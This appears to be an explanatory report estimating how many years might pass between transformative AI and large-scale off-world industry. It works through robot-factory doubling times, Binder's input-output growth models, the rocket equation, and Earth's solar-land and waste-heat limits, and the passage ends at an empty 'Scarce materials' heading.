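# How soon after transformative AI large-scale space industry could begin

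## What is being timed, and the stages that make up the delay

Large-scale space industry would consist of mines, refineries, power plants and factories that work beyond Earth on material found there. Today's space business is mostly satellites built on Earth. The larger kind could come soon if AI that can do the work of researchers and engineers speeds up technology, robots take over physical labour, and robot-run factories build more factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, extends this reasoning to space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and many materials that are scarce on Earth are far more plentiful in asteroids, moons and other planets, so space industry that kept growing could become far larger than all industry on Earth. A country or company that built it first could turn a brief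 technological lead into a huge material one. How long everyone else would have to agree on rules depends on the delay between the AI and the industry.

As of late 2026 no large-scale space industry exists. The US Government Accountability Office's *Moon Mining* (2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated any technology in an active lunar mining operation, and that a mine would first need power, water and roads. In March 2025 a drill test on the Moon ended early when the vehicle carrying the drill toppled into a crater, but a soil-analysing instrument on the same mission worked, and NASA's separate test of a dust shield also succeeded. The equipment maker Vermeer and the start-up Interlune have a prototype excavator designed for up to 100 tonnes of lunar soil an hour, and The Construction Index's *Out of this world* gives 2028 as their target for a machine ready to fly. Rockets are further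 along. ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught the upper stage of Starship, its very large rocket, at the launch tower for the first time, on the vehicle's second trip to orbit, though the booster exploded. SpaceX has yet to show that it can refuel the ship in orbit, which The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026) says the lunar version needs. NASA hopes to land astronauts by 2028 and to build a permanent base early in the 2030s, a schedule that the Los Angeles Times' *A half century after Apollo, L.A.'s space economy is getting a boost* (2026) calls aggressive.

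### Starting the clock

The delay starts when transformative AI arrives, but the term has several competing definitions. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe it as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* considers systems that can automate essentially all work.

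The choice of definition can move the start of the delay by years. Defining transformative AI by its effects is of little use for timing, because those effects may include the industrial growth whose date is in question. Such a definition is also vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called it far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would mean. If the definition requires AI to do all work, including physical labour, then capable robots already exist when the delay begins, and the years spent developing them are not counted. Some economists use a much lower threshold. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, speak of transformative effects in a scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. That is the most extreme of their three scenarios, and it still falls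 well short of nearly all cognitive work.

For timing, the most useful definition of transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, at competitive cost. Cost matters because a system that matched an engineer at a hundred times the salary would be too expensive to use for building many factories. The definition does not require robots, so the time needed to make enough of them counts as part of the delay.

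### Three places to stop it

The earliest sensible endpoint for the delay is first extraction, when someone mines off-world material and uses it in commercially useful amounts. Propellant made from lunar ice and sold to spacecraft operators would count, but a few kilograms of soil brought back for laboratory study would not.

The milestone of mostly self-built growth is reached when off-world industry expands mainly with equipment it makes itself. The main measure is closure, the share by mass of a factory's own parts that it can make from local material. Building 100 tonnes of new plant requires ten tonnes of parts from Earth at 90 per cent closure, but 50 tonnes at 50 per cent, where rocket launches still limit how fast the industry can grow.

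Off-world industry overtakes Earth when it uses more energy than all industry on Earth. Humanity uses about 18 to 20 terawatts (trillion watts). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is consistent with this, putting human energy production at roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 17 of some 174,000 terawatts. Industry in the narrow sense uses only part of humanity's total, so 20 terawatts is a slightly high threshold for today. It may be too low later, because industry on Earth would be growing too. The same paper estimates that solar collectors on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could raise world energy use a hundredfold, in which case off-world industry would have to pass some 2,000 terawatts.

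A forecast of "space industry within ten years" has no definite meaning until its author picks one of these. Even within a single programme, the dates can be twenty years apart. UA.News' *China proposes testing lunar resource extraction by 2030* describes a roadmap by Wu Weiren, chief designer of China's lunar programme, and his team. It calls for a test of at least one extraction technology by 2030, a small demonstration plant by 2040, and full-scale extraction by 2050. None of these stages amounts to industry that builds itself.

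*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It recommends defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI can do and how much of it there is, and only then estimating how long the technology would take. GDP growth is a poor substitute for a defined technology, since an economy could grow a hundredfold without the figure showing whether people had reached the stars.

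### The delay as a sum

With a start and a stop in place, the delay breaks into parts:

delay = time to build robots and factories on Earth + time to decide to go and to launch + travel time + time to make extraction work + (number of doublings × doubling time)

First extraction happens during the fourth term. Growth becomes mostly self-built at the end of that term, once mining, refining and local manufacture work well enough together. Only overtaking Earth requires the last term, in which the industry multiplies.

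A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in each equal stretch of time, so the number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of how many times larger it must become:

number of doublings = log2(final mass / starting mass)

Suppose a seed factory, the first equipment sent from Earth to build more equipment from local material, weighs 100 tonnes and must grow to 100,000 tonnes of equipment. That is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings (log2(1,000) ≈ 10), which takes about ten years at one doubling a year. The same formula works with power in place of mass.

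The number of doublings needed falls only with the logarithm of the first shipment's mass. A seed ten times heavier needs about 3.3 fewer doublings, while halving the doubling time halves the whole growth period.

Invented figures can illustrate the timing of the milestones. Suppose the robots and factories on Earth take two years, the decision and launch take one, and the trip to the Moon takes a few days. Extraction would begin after a year of work on the site. Two years later, the plant would run on 10 megawatts and build most of its own expansion. Growing from 10 megawatts to 20 terawatts is a two-million-fold increase, or about 21 doublings.

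| Milestone | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| First extraction | year 4 | year 4 |
| Mostly self-built growth | year 6 | year 6 |
| Overtaking Earth | year 27 | year 11 |

Two forecasters could agree on everything up to year 6 and still differ by 16 years about when off-world industry overtakes Earth's. A forecaster could also be wrong by years about rockets and hardly change the predicted date of overtaking. If Earth's industry had grown a hundredfold in the meantime, off-world industry would need six or seven more doublings to overtake it.

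The multiplication in the last term assumes a fixed doubling time, but the doubling time may change. Factories usually get cheaper to build as firms build more of them, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the stock of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take a year and a half in total and the three after that take nine months. At that pace, 21 doublings would take just under six years instead of 21. No real industry could keep speeding up like this forever, but much of the disagreement about dates can come from an assumption about learning that a forecast may never state. Shortages have the opposite effect, since later doublings take longer if the best ore or the sunniest ground runs out.

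### Which stages can overlap

Some of the stages can overlap, so the sum of their lengths is the longest delay they can produce. Governments and companies can decide to go ahead, and build rockets, while robot factories on Earth are still multiplying. Engineers can test much of the mining equipment before any of it flies. NASA has already run lunar solar arrays in a chamber that imitates the vacuum and temperatures of space, as GAO notes, and has tested a process for making carbon monoxide, a step towards fuel, on simulated moon dust. Prospecting robots could survey a site years before the seed factory arrives. Some of the work may be finished before the delay begins, since NASA, China and several companies are pursuing lunar programmes for reasons unrelated to transformative AI.

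Other steps must happen in sequence. A seed factory cannot start growing until it has made the trip and landed, however well it is planned. A test in real lunar gravity and dust requires a landing, and if the test fails, the repaired machine needs another. Doublings must also happen one after another, because the machines from one round build the next.

Travel time can also add to the delay after the first landing. If closure is low, each round of growth needs parts from Earth, and the trip lengthens every doubling unless planners send the parts well in advance. This adds days on the Moon, but could add much more on an asteroid or Mercury.

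### Delta-v and the rocket equation

Delta-v is the change in speed a spacecraft must make to complete a trip. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 how it determines the propellant, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Epoch AI cites him as evidence that careful calculation can run far ahead of engineering. His equation is:

delta-v = exhaust speed × ln(mass with propellant / mass without propellant)

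Under the rocket equation, each extra kilometre per second multiplies the starting mass. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a methane engine's exhaust leaves at about 3.5. The mass ratio, which is the starting mass divided by the mass left once the propellant is burned, is therefore nearly 15. Propellant would have to make up around 93 per cent of a single-stage rocket, leaving the rest for structure, engines and cargo. Real rockets ease the problem by dropping empty stages. Escaping from the Moon's surface takes about 2.4 kilometres per second, for which the same engine needs a mass ratio of only 2. This is one reason to make propellant and metal off-world, which engineers call in-situ resource use, instead of launching them from Earth.

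### Energy payback time

A power source has to run for a while before it has returned the energy that went into building it, and that period is its energy payback time. If a kilogram of solar panel takes 200 megajoules to make and delivers 100 watts, it pays back in two million seconds, or 23 days. (Both figures are there only for the arithmetic.)

Payback time limits how fast an industry that runs on its own power can double. If all its output goes into building more panels, the industry grows exponentially and doubles in 0.69 times the payback time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or 16 days in the example. If only a tenth of its power went into new panels, doubling would take ten times as long, 160 days. Mining, hauling and chip-making can slow growth further, and only better panels or power from somewhere else can make it faster than the energy limit allows.

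### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a conservative scenario and an aggressive one for the decade after AI matches the combined research effort of humans. Research effort grows about fivefold a year in the first and 25-fold in the second. According to the paper, either pace would probably be enough to fit a century of technological progress into ten years, even allowing for slow physical experiments.

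A fast takeoff would shorten the delay most where the holdup is design, such as working out how to refine lunar soil or raise closure, and would do little for the length of an orbit. Its effect on building and testing is disputed. In a paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that abundant AI labour could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace many trials with simulation. That reply is stronger for fields with good data than for mining on the Moon, where nobody has yet run a working operation that could be used to build or check a simulation. Early landings may therefore shorten the delay more than their small cargoes suggest, because they would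 supply measurements that a much faster research effort could use.

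## From capable AI to factories on Earth that build more factories

When the delay begins, AI can do nearly all the thinking in an economy but has few machines to do physical work. A company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI engineer in minutes, but building another robot takes steel, motors and time on an assembly line. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over physical work later than desk work, and then to improve at it more slowly. Desk work produces documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, but they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A complex factory also takes longer to build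 than an AI system takes to train.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Output could start rising before capable robots exist. Davidson and Hadshar expect a period in which AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise them. They guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run firms would add a factor of three, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI and moved into manual ones would add a factor of two. Together, these gains would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, within a few years according to Forethought's forum summary of the note.

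That figure includes labour but not machines, and even perfect managers would not give a steelworks more furnaces. In the calculations below, running every American plant for all 168 hours of the week raises the growth rate that its equipment could support by a factor of only 2.3, so most of a tenfold rise would have to wait for new equipment.

Robots would then replace the workers. A group of factories could reproduce together, each making parts for the others' machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the stock of robots would at first double in about a year. One starts from US manufacturing in 2022, when manufacturers added value worth roughly half of their buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, their stock of these would have doubled in about two years, and better management by AI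 might cut that time by a factor of two to four.

The other route starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would cost far more than renting existing ones, which would lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI engineering would bring it back to about one year. They trust this route less. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

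Later still, Davidson and Hadshar expect the machines to shrink, since small things are quicker to build. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the pair take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for advanced nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build almost anything. Living things show that fast copying is possible, but not when engineers could match it. A forecast of space industry should not rely on this stage, and the pair call their whole note rough.

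### How fast an economy can copy itself

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a better-grounded estimate. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, which is close to the definition of transformative AI used here. He starts from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

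The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to turn such data into a maximum growth rate. A made-up economy with two industries shows how. Each machine can either smelt 10 tonnes of steel a year or build two new machines a year. A new machine needs 5 tonnes of steel, and nothing wears out. Out of 100 machines, suppose 50 smelt and 50 build. The smelters produce 500 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the builders need for 100 new machines. In symbols:

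growth rate = 1 / (builders per new machine a year + smelters per new machine a year) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 per year

If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles every 0.69 years, or about eight months. No other split does better. Steel piles up with 60 machines smelting and 40 building, and the builders run out of steel with 40 smelting and 60 building. In either case, the economy gains only 80 machines a year. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.9 and the doubling time would rise to about nine months.

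With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. Per unit of output, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it needs in place. The solution in which every industry's output is positive gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

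Binder applied this to the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year using 2017 production methods. Output takes decades to double today because people consume about four-fifths of it, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Investing much more now would make little sense because there would be no workers for the extra factories. Robots could staff them, which would make the additional investment worthwhile.

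The more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), from the series his article draws on, shows how the doubling time lengthens as he adds realistic costs. The table lists the doubling times in years.

| What the calculation includes | Round-the-clock staffing, with normal stoppages | No stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
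| Plus dearer mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction lags | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus a share of output for consumption | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots and computing add little because they would be cheap next to the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. If both robots and computing were ten times more expensive, the doubling time under round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*. Growth would still be fast, but ten doublings would take about six years longer. These figures do not quite support the claim in Binder's article that even a tenfold rise in these costs would make no significant difference.

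Construction time slows growth because materials sit in half-built factories while the rest of the economy doubles. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. In the table, Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

Consumption has a larger effect. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double about every 20 months. He thinks countries and companies would reinvest more than half to keep up with rivals, but this is a guess about politics that can't be tested with input-output tables.

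### Why the first doubling takes longest

Today's economy is like the made-up one would be if its machines were in the wrong jobs. Suppose 75 of the 100 machines smelt, 25 build new machines, and none can switch. The builders make 50 new machines a year, half the best rate, and most of the steel goes to waste until enough new builders join them. The United States is short of machinery in a similar way. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of its output today but 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix.

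*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (Binder, 2026) models the shift from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one. It uses a simplified economy of 71 industries and holds consumption at today's level while an optimising program decides where to invest. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per unit of output. They take 2.4 years to double with round-the-clock work and no construction lag, or about four years with plausible lags. The next doubling takes about two more years, and by then the mix is close to the fastest-growing one.

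The number of robots starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The result is fairly robust to less favourable assumptions. Electricity still doubles in under seven years if the economy saves only 30 per cent of its output and every project takes an extra year to start producing.

A simpler calculation in the same work gives a similar answer. If investors put 13 per cent of GDP, the share that now goes into physical capital, into a separate robot economy, total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve if they put in only 0.1 per cent.

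These are best cases in that the optimising program uses information about what the economy will need years later, which real investors lack. Binder also starts with automation already mature. He concedes that investors may hesitate and that early robot-run construction may be slow, but notes that firms may offset this by starting to shift towards robots before the AI is ready. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation with slower growth than Binder's for the automated factories themselves, in which their number grows 1.75-fold every two years and so doubles about every two and a half.

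### Faster methods, and the limit that energy sets

All of this assumes the methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) relaxes that assumption but still considers only methods that somebody has already used. An automated mine needs no offices, lunches or driver's cabs. Firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. They could also go back to methods of the 1940s, which needed more workers and less machinery. Binder's central estimate with such changes is a doubling every four to eight months. However, the estimates of how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment came from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and Binder had no measurements to support them.

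At these speeds lags matter much more, as a simple formula shows:

g = k × e^(−g × lag)

Here k is the growth rate without the lag, and g is the growth rate with it. If k is 2 a year, which means a doubling every four months, and the lag is half a year, the equation gives g = 1.13 a year, or a doubling every seven months. Doubling k to 4 only shortens the doubling time to about five months, because the wait for each factory has become the main constraint.

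He then allowed for technology that nobody yet makes at scale and asked how fast an economy could grow if energy were the only limit. Today's large solar plants take about a year to produce the energy that went into them, largely because manufacturers build panels to survive 25 years outdoors. He designed panels to last one year, made of plastic sheets that weigh 100 grams per square metre and carry two light-absorbing layers of perovskite (a crystal that works in very thin films), each half a micrometre thick. Robots would roll them out on the ground and staple them down. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system would take 0.9 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers, so it would produce that much energy in about ten days.

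The factories that make the panels and smelt the aluminium take energy to build as well. A smelter that runs for 30 years spreads that cost thinly, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks nearly every smelter is new. The faster the growth, the more this adds:

energy payback time = 10.4 days + 154 × g (with g per day)

The growth rate can be at most one divided by the payback time, which gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. His designs with other distances, with and without storage, have doubling times of 9 to 23 days, and slow transport between factories raises the longest to about a month. Overall, the doubling time is roughly two to four weeks.

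That is an upper limit on speed, and it covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, and he found them harder to work out from first principles. With today's methods, completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The design also needs a battery catalyst to last a year, but tests have run it for only a few hundred hours. The panels use caesium, and known reserves would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times what humanity uses now, unless engineers found a substitute. Weekly or monthly doublings would therefore come only after years of engineering, and they have little bearing on the first rockets.

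### What robot makers produce now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate present production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
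| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, three times as long as Davidson and Hadshar expect for self-copying factories. The much better figure for humanoids means little so far, because production started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

Precision reducers are the part most likely to run short. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If all the suitable reducers made each year went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres, whereas chips must be accurate to nanometres, so Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand. They consider output of 10 to 30 times today's level plausible by 2030 if demand surges.

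Building factories adds an initial delay. Chinese firms can build a plant in six to nine months when cost is not a constraint. Western firms usually take two years or more, though an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. By the report's estimate, about 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so a shortage of workers should not prevent this.

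Denain and Rivière also looked at past surges in demand. America's synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing during the Second World War, even with government funding. In the closest comparisons, surges made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. If useful robots set off such a surge at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that people run the factories and leave out robots that build robots. Even so, yearly production of that size is in the same range as Binder's 20 million robots in use by the fourth year. The two methods are quite different but roughly agree about the first few years, which matter most for supplying an early space programme.

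### What could slow the build-out

Some people who accept the rest of the argument worry about chip fabrication. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through a plant, and the plants depend on a small supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Binder, commenting on his own posts as djbinder, replied that chip-making takes up only a small share of the economy's equipment, so planners could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. His answer assumes that AI workers need roughly as much computing as a human brain. He grants that a requirement a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects it would be temporary. Estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, so this assumption is very uncertain. His reply also describes an economy already arranged for growth, so chips could still be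 short in the first two or three years, while that rearrangement is under way.

Robots could eventually end the shortage themselves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine the materials and build and run the chip plants, and the extra chips are used to train better AI. Each cycle can't finish until a new chip plant is built, so the loop would help the second wave of factories more than the first.

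Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task and that it does not need rare skill. Even a fivefold increase before the shortage began would be ample for a space programme.

Slow adoption is a more serious problem for the timing. According to a feature in the IMF's magazine (2025), AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but judging by history, its full economic effect will take time. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer to whether an industrial explosion will happen, but not to how long it will take after transformative AI, because a few years could be most of that delay.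 He argues more convincingly that firms would take on AI workers much as they take on skilled people, which needs less reorganisation than switching from steam to electric power. Where regulators hold robots back, he expects production to move to a more permissive state or country.

The forum essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a much longer path. It forecasts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their successors, between 2028 and 2032. But it argues that these systems would learn new skills only when someone trained the next model, which takes weeks to months each time. Growth in computing power would slow at about the same time because lithography machines are in limited supply. In this forecast, robots become widely useful in 2030–34, and automated industry matches human industry in 2034–39. AI progress would be sure to take off only once computing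 power had grown a thousandfold, by 2044–50.

The writer offers this as an upper bound and gives even odds of a takeoff by 2032. One commenter objected that investors would start mass-producing robots before the robots were profitable, as they did with data centres. The disagreement with Binder is smaller than the twenty years in the title suggest, because most of those years come after robots have matched human industry. The wait from self-improving AI to that point is six or seven years, compared with four years to reach Binder's 20 million robots.

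Economists have broader doubts about explosive growth. Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* that most of them expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, and he argues that this amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. A common worry is that growth will be limited by energy and by land, which nobody can manufacture. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that some resource must eventually stop growth, but points out that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves plenty of room for the first several doublings, and the room left after them would affect when industry leaves Earth. Oil would run short sooner than land. According to Binder, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would, at today's costs, take closer to two years than one to double.

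Haircuts and childcare would also stay slow, and they would make up a growing share of GDP as manufactured goods got cheaper. This would hardly matter for space industry, which needs steel and machines.

The strongest objection to Binder's work came from a forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The user wrote that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. Binder's calculations show how fast factories could copy themselves if their owners wanted little else, but they don't establish whether the owners would want that or whether robots will be as capable as he assumes. Growth statistics may not settle the question soon. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, compares current growth with simulations of earlier trends and counts a reading as strong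 evidence only if it exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated outcomes. Robot production and machine tool orders should change well before that measure does.

### When the factories could equip a space programme

A space programme would not have to wait for the whole economy to double. A thousand rockets, each containing 300 tonnes of steel, would use less than 0.02 per cent of the nearly two billion tonnes the world makes each year. The programme would mainly buy machinery and metals, which double within months in Binder's model, long before electricity does. The slow part is building the first generation of working robot factories and acquiring the gearboxes, tooling and experience they need.

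A reasonable estimate is that robot factories could turn out rockets, landers and mining machines in the thousands three to seven years after transformative AI. Three years would require good robots to exist already when the AI arrives, and a government or very rich company to convert car plants in the first year. Wartime urgency might shorten this to two years. Binder's model and Epoch AI's production estimates both suggest around four or five years. At the upper end, robots take two or three years to become useful and industry needs another three to five to convert, as in the forum essay. It could take ten years or more if robots' hands stay clumsy for a long time, or if firms adopt robots as slowly as they adopted electric motors.

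The illustrative timeline in the previous section allowed two years for this stage. If the stage takes three to seven years instead and nothing overlaps, first extraction moves from year 4 to between years 5 and 9. But much of this stage could overlap with decisions and rocket-building, and a government that wanted an early start could send the first mining machines from ordinary human-run factories. The robot factories matter most later, when the programme needs thousands of tonnes of equipment.

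## When industry would gain more by leaving Earth than by growing on it

Factories that can build rockets and mining machines can also build more factories. On Earth, the new factories would have air, water, roads and spare parts nearby, while machines sent into space would have to survive the trip and then work in dust and vacuum. An owner who wanted only the largest possible industry would send machines into space once they could multiply faster there than on Earth. When that happens depends on how soon growth on Earth reaches a limit.

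### How many doublings fit on Earth

Energy is the easiest limit to calculate. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder's thin plastic solar panels would convert a quarter of that, and dust, heat and wiring would take a fifth of the result, leaving 40 watts. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, so panels on all of it would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts now, which gives:

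6,000 / 18 ≈ 330, and log2(330) ≈ 8.4 doublings

A separate estimate on the physicist Tom Murphy's blog, Do the Math, is about 7,000 terawatts for panels that are 20 per cent efficient.

At one doubling a year, the pace that Forethought and Binder both think possible with roughly today's technology, 8.4 doublings take about eight and a half years. At one a month, they take about eight and a half months. But the early doublings would be slower. In Binder's model, the first two doublings of electricity take about six years. If total energy use grows at the same pace as electricity, yearly doublings after that would fill the land about 12 years from the start, and monthly doublings would fill it in about six and a half years.

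People would object long before panels covered every farm and forest. Panels on a tenth of the land would deliver 600 terawatts, or five doublings of current energy use. Panels on an area equal to everything people have built on so far would deliver only 60, which is less than two doublings. Countries would also reach their limits at different times. Covering the whole of Japan would yield about 15 terawatts, some 27 times what the country uses now, so it would run out of room after fewer than five doublings. Public opposition in the strictest countries would not limit growth everywhere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster growth in countries whose governments are readier to ignore environmental rules.

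The sea offers more room. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2008), expected people to colonise Antarctica and the oceans long before space, because both are far less harsh and have plenty of sunlight and materials. Floating panels on every ocean would add nearly two more doublings. The estimate that under 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times today's energy is too optimistic for real panels, because it includes all the sunlight that falls on the area. At 40 watts per square metre, panels would need to cover about 45 million square kilometres, or 12 per cent of the oceans, to supply that much.

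### Heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth must radiate into space. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview about very fast growth, treats this as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around. Fusion or fission would free an economy from covering the land with panels, but it would add heat that the planet would not otherwise receive. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

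warming = 288 × ((1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1)

Here 288 kelvin is Earth's average surface temperature, and absorbed sunlight is about 121,000 terawatts. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. The table shows when waste heat would matter if the energy came from fusion or fission, with the solar limits for comparison.

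| Energy use on Earth (terawatts) | Doublings from today | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5.1 | Solar panels cover a tenth of the land |
| 1,700 | 6.6 | Waste heat warms Earth by 1 °C |
| 6,000 | 8.4 | Solar panels cover all the land |
| 10,400 | 9.2 | Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C |
| 21,500 | 10.2 | Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C |
| 87,000 | 12.2 | Waste heat warms Earth by 42 °C |

Balbi and Lingam take 6 °C from models in which rapid warming of that size causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 °C, Earth could lose much of its water as vapour rose high into the atmosphere and escaped. The table's last row covers an example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth and cause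 tens of degrees of warming.

These figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out further warming from changes in the atmosphere. Politics might also stop growth well before biological limits did. Governments have struggled for decades over about a degree of warming from greenhouse gases, and waste heat would add another degree after fewer than seven doublings.

Solar power usually adds less heat because the sunlight was arriving anyway, but panels still warm the planet if they are darker than the ground beneath them. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they delivered. Real panels can add much more. On desert that reflects 30 per cent of the light, a panel that reflected nothing would absorb an extra 60 watts per square metre while delivering 40. Over dark ocean, the extra heat would be small.

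To get around the heat limit, the factories and computers that use the energy would have to leave Earth along with the power generation, because energy beamed down from orbit would still end up as heat on Earth.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use a simple formula for the time left before any such limit:

time = k / r

Here r is the yearly growth rate, and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can grow before it reaches the limit. If the limit is the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, k is about 10. Electricity demand from data centres has recently grown by 15 per cent a year. If total energy use grew at that rate, the oceans would boil in 67 years. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would get there in 14 years. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that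 Earth would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain if industry moved off Earth.

The calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it starts with Earth at about 255 kelvin instead of 288. Correcting this brings the date forward by only about five years at 15 per cent growth.

### Scarce materials

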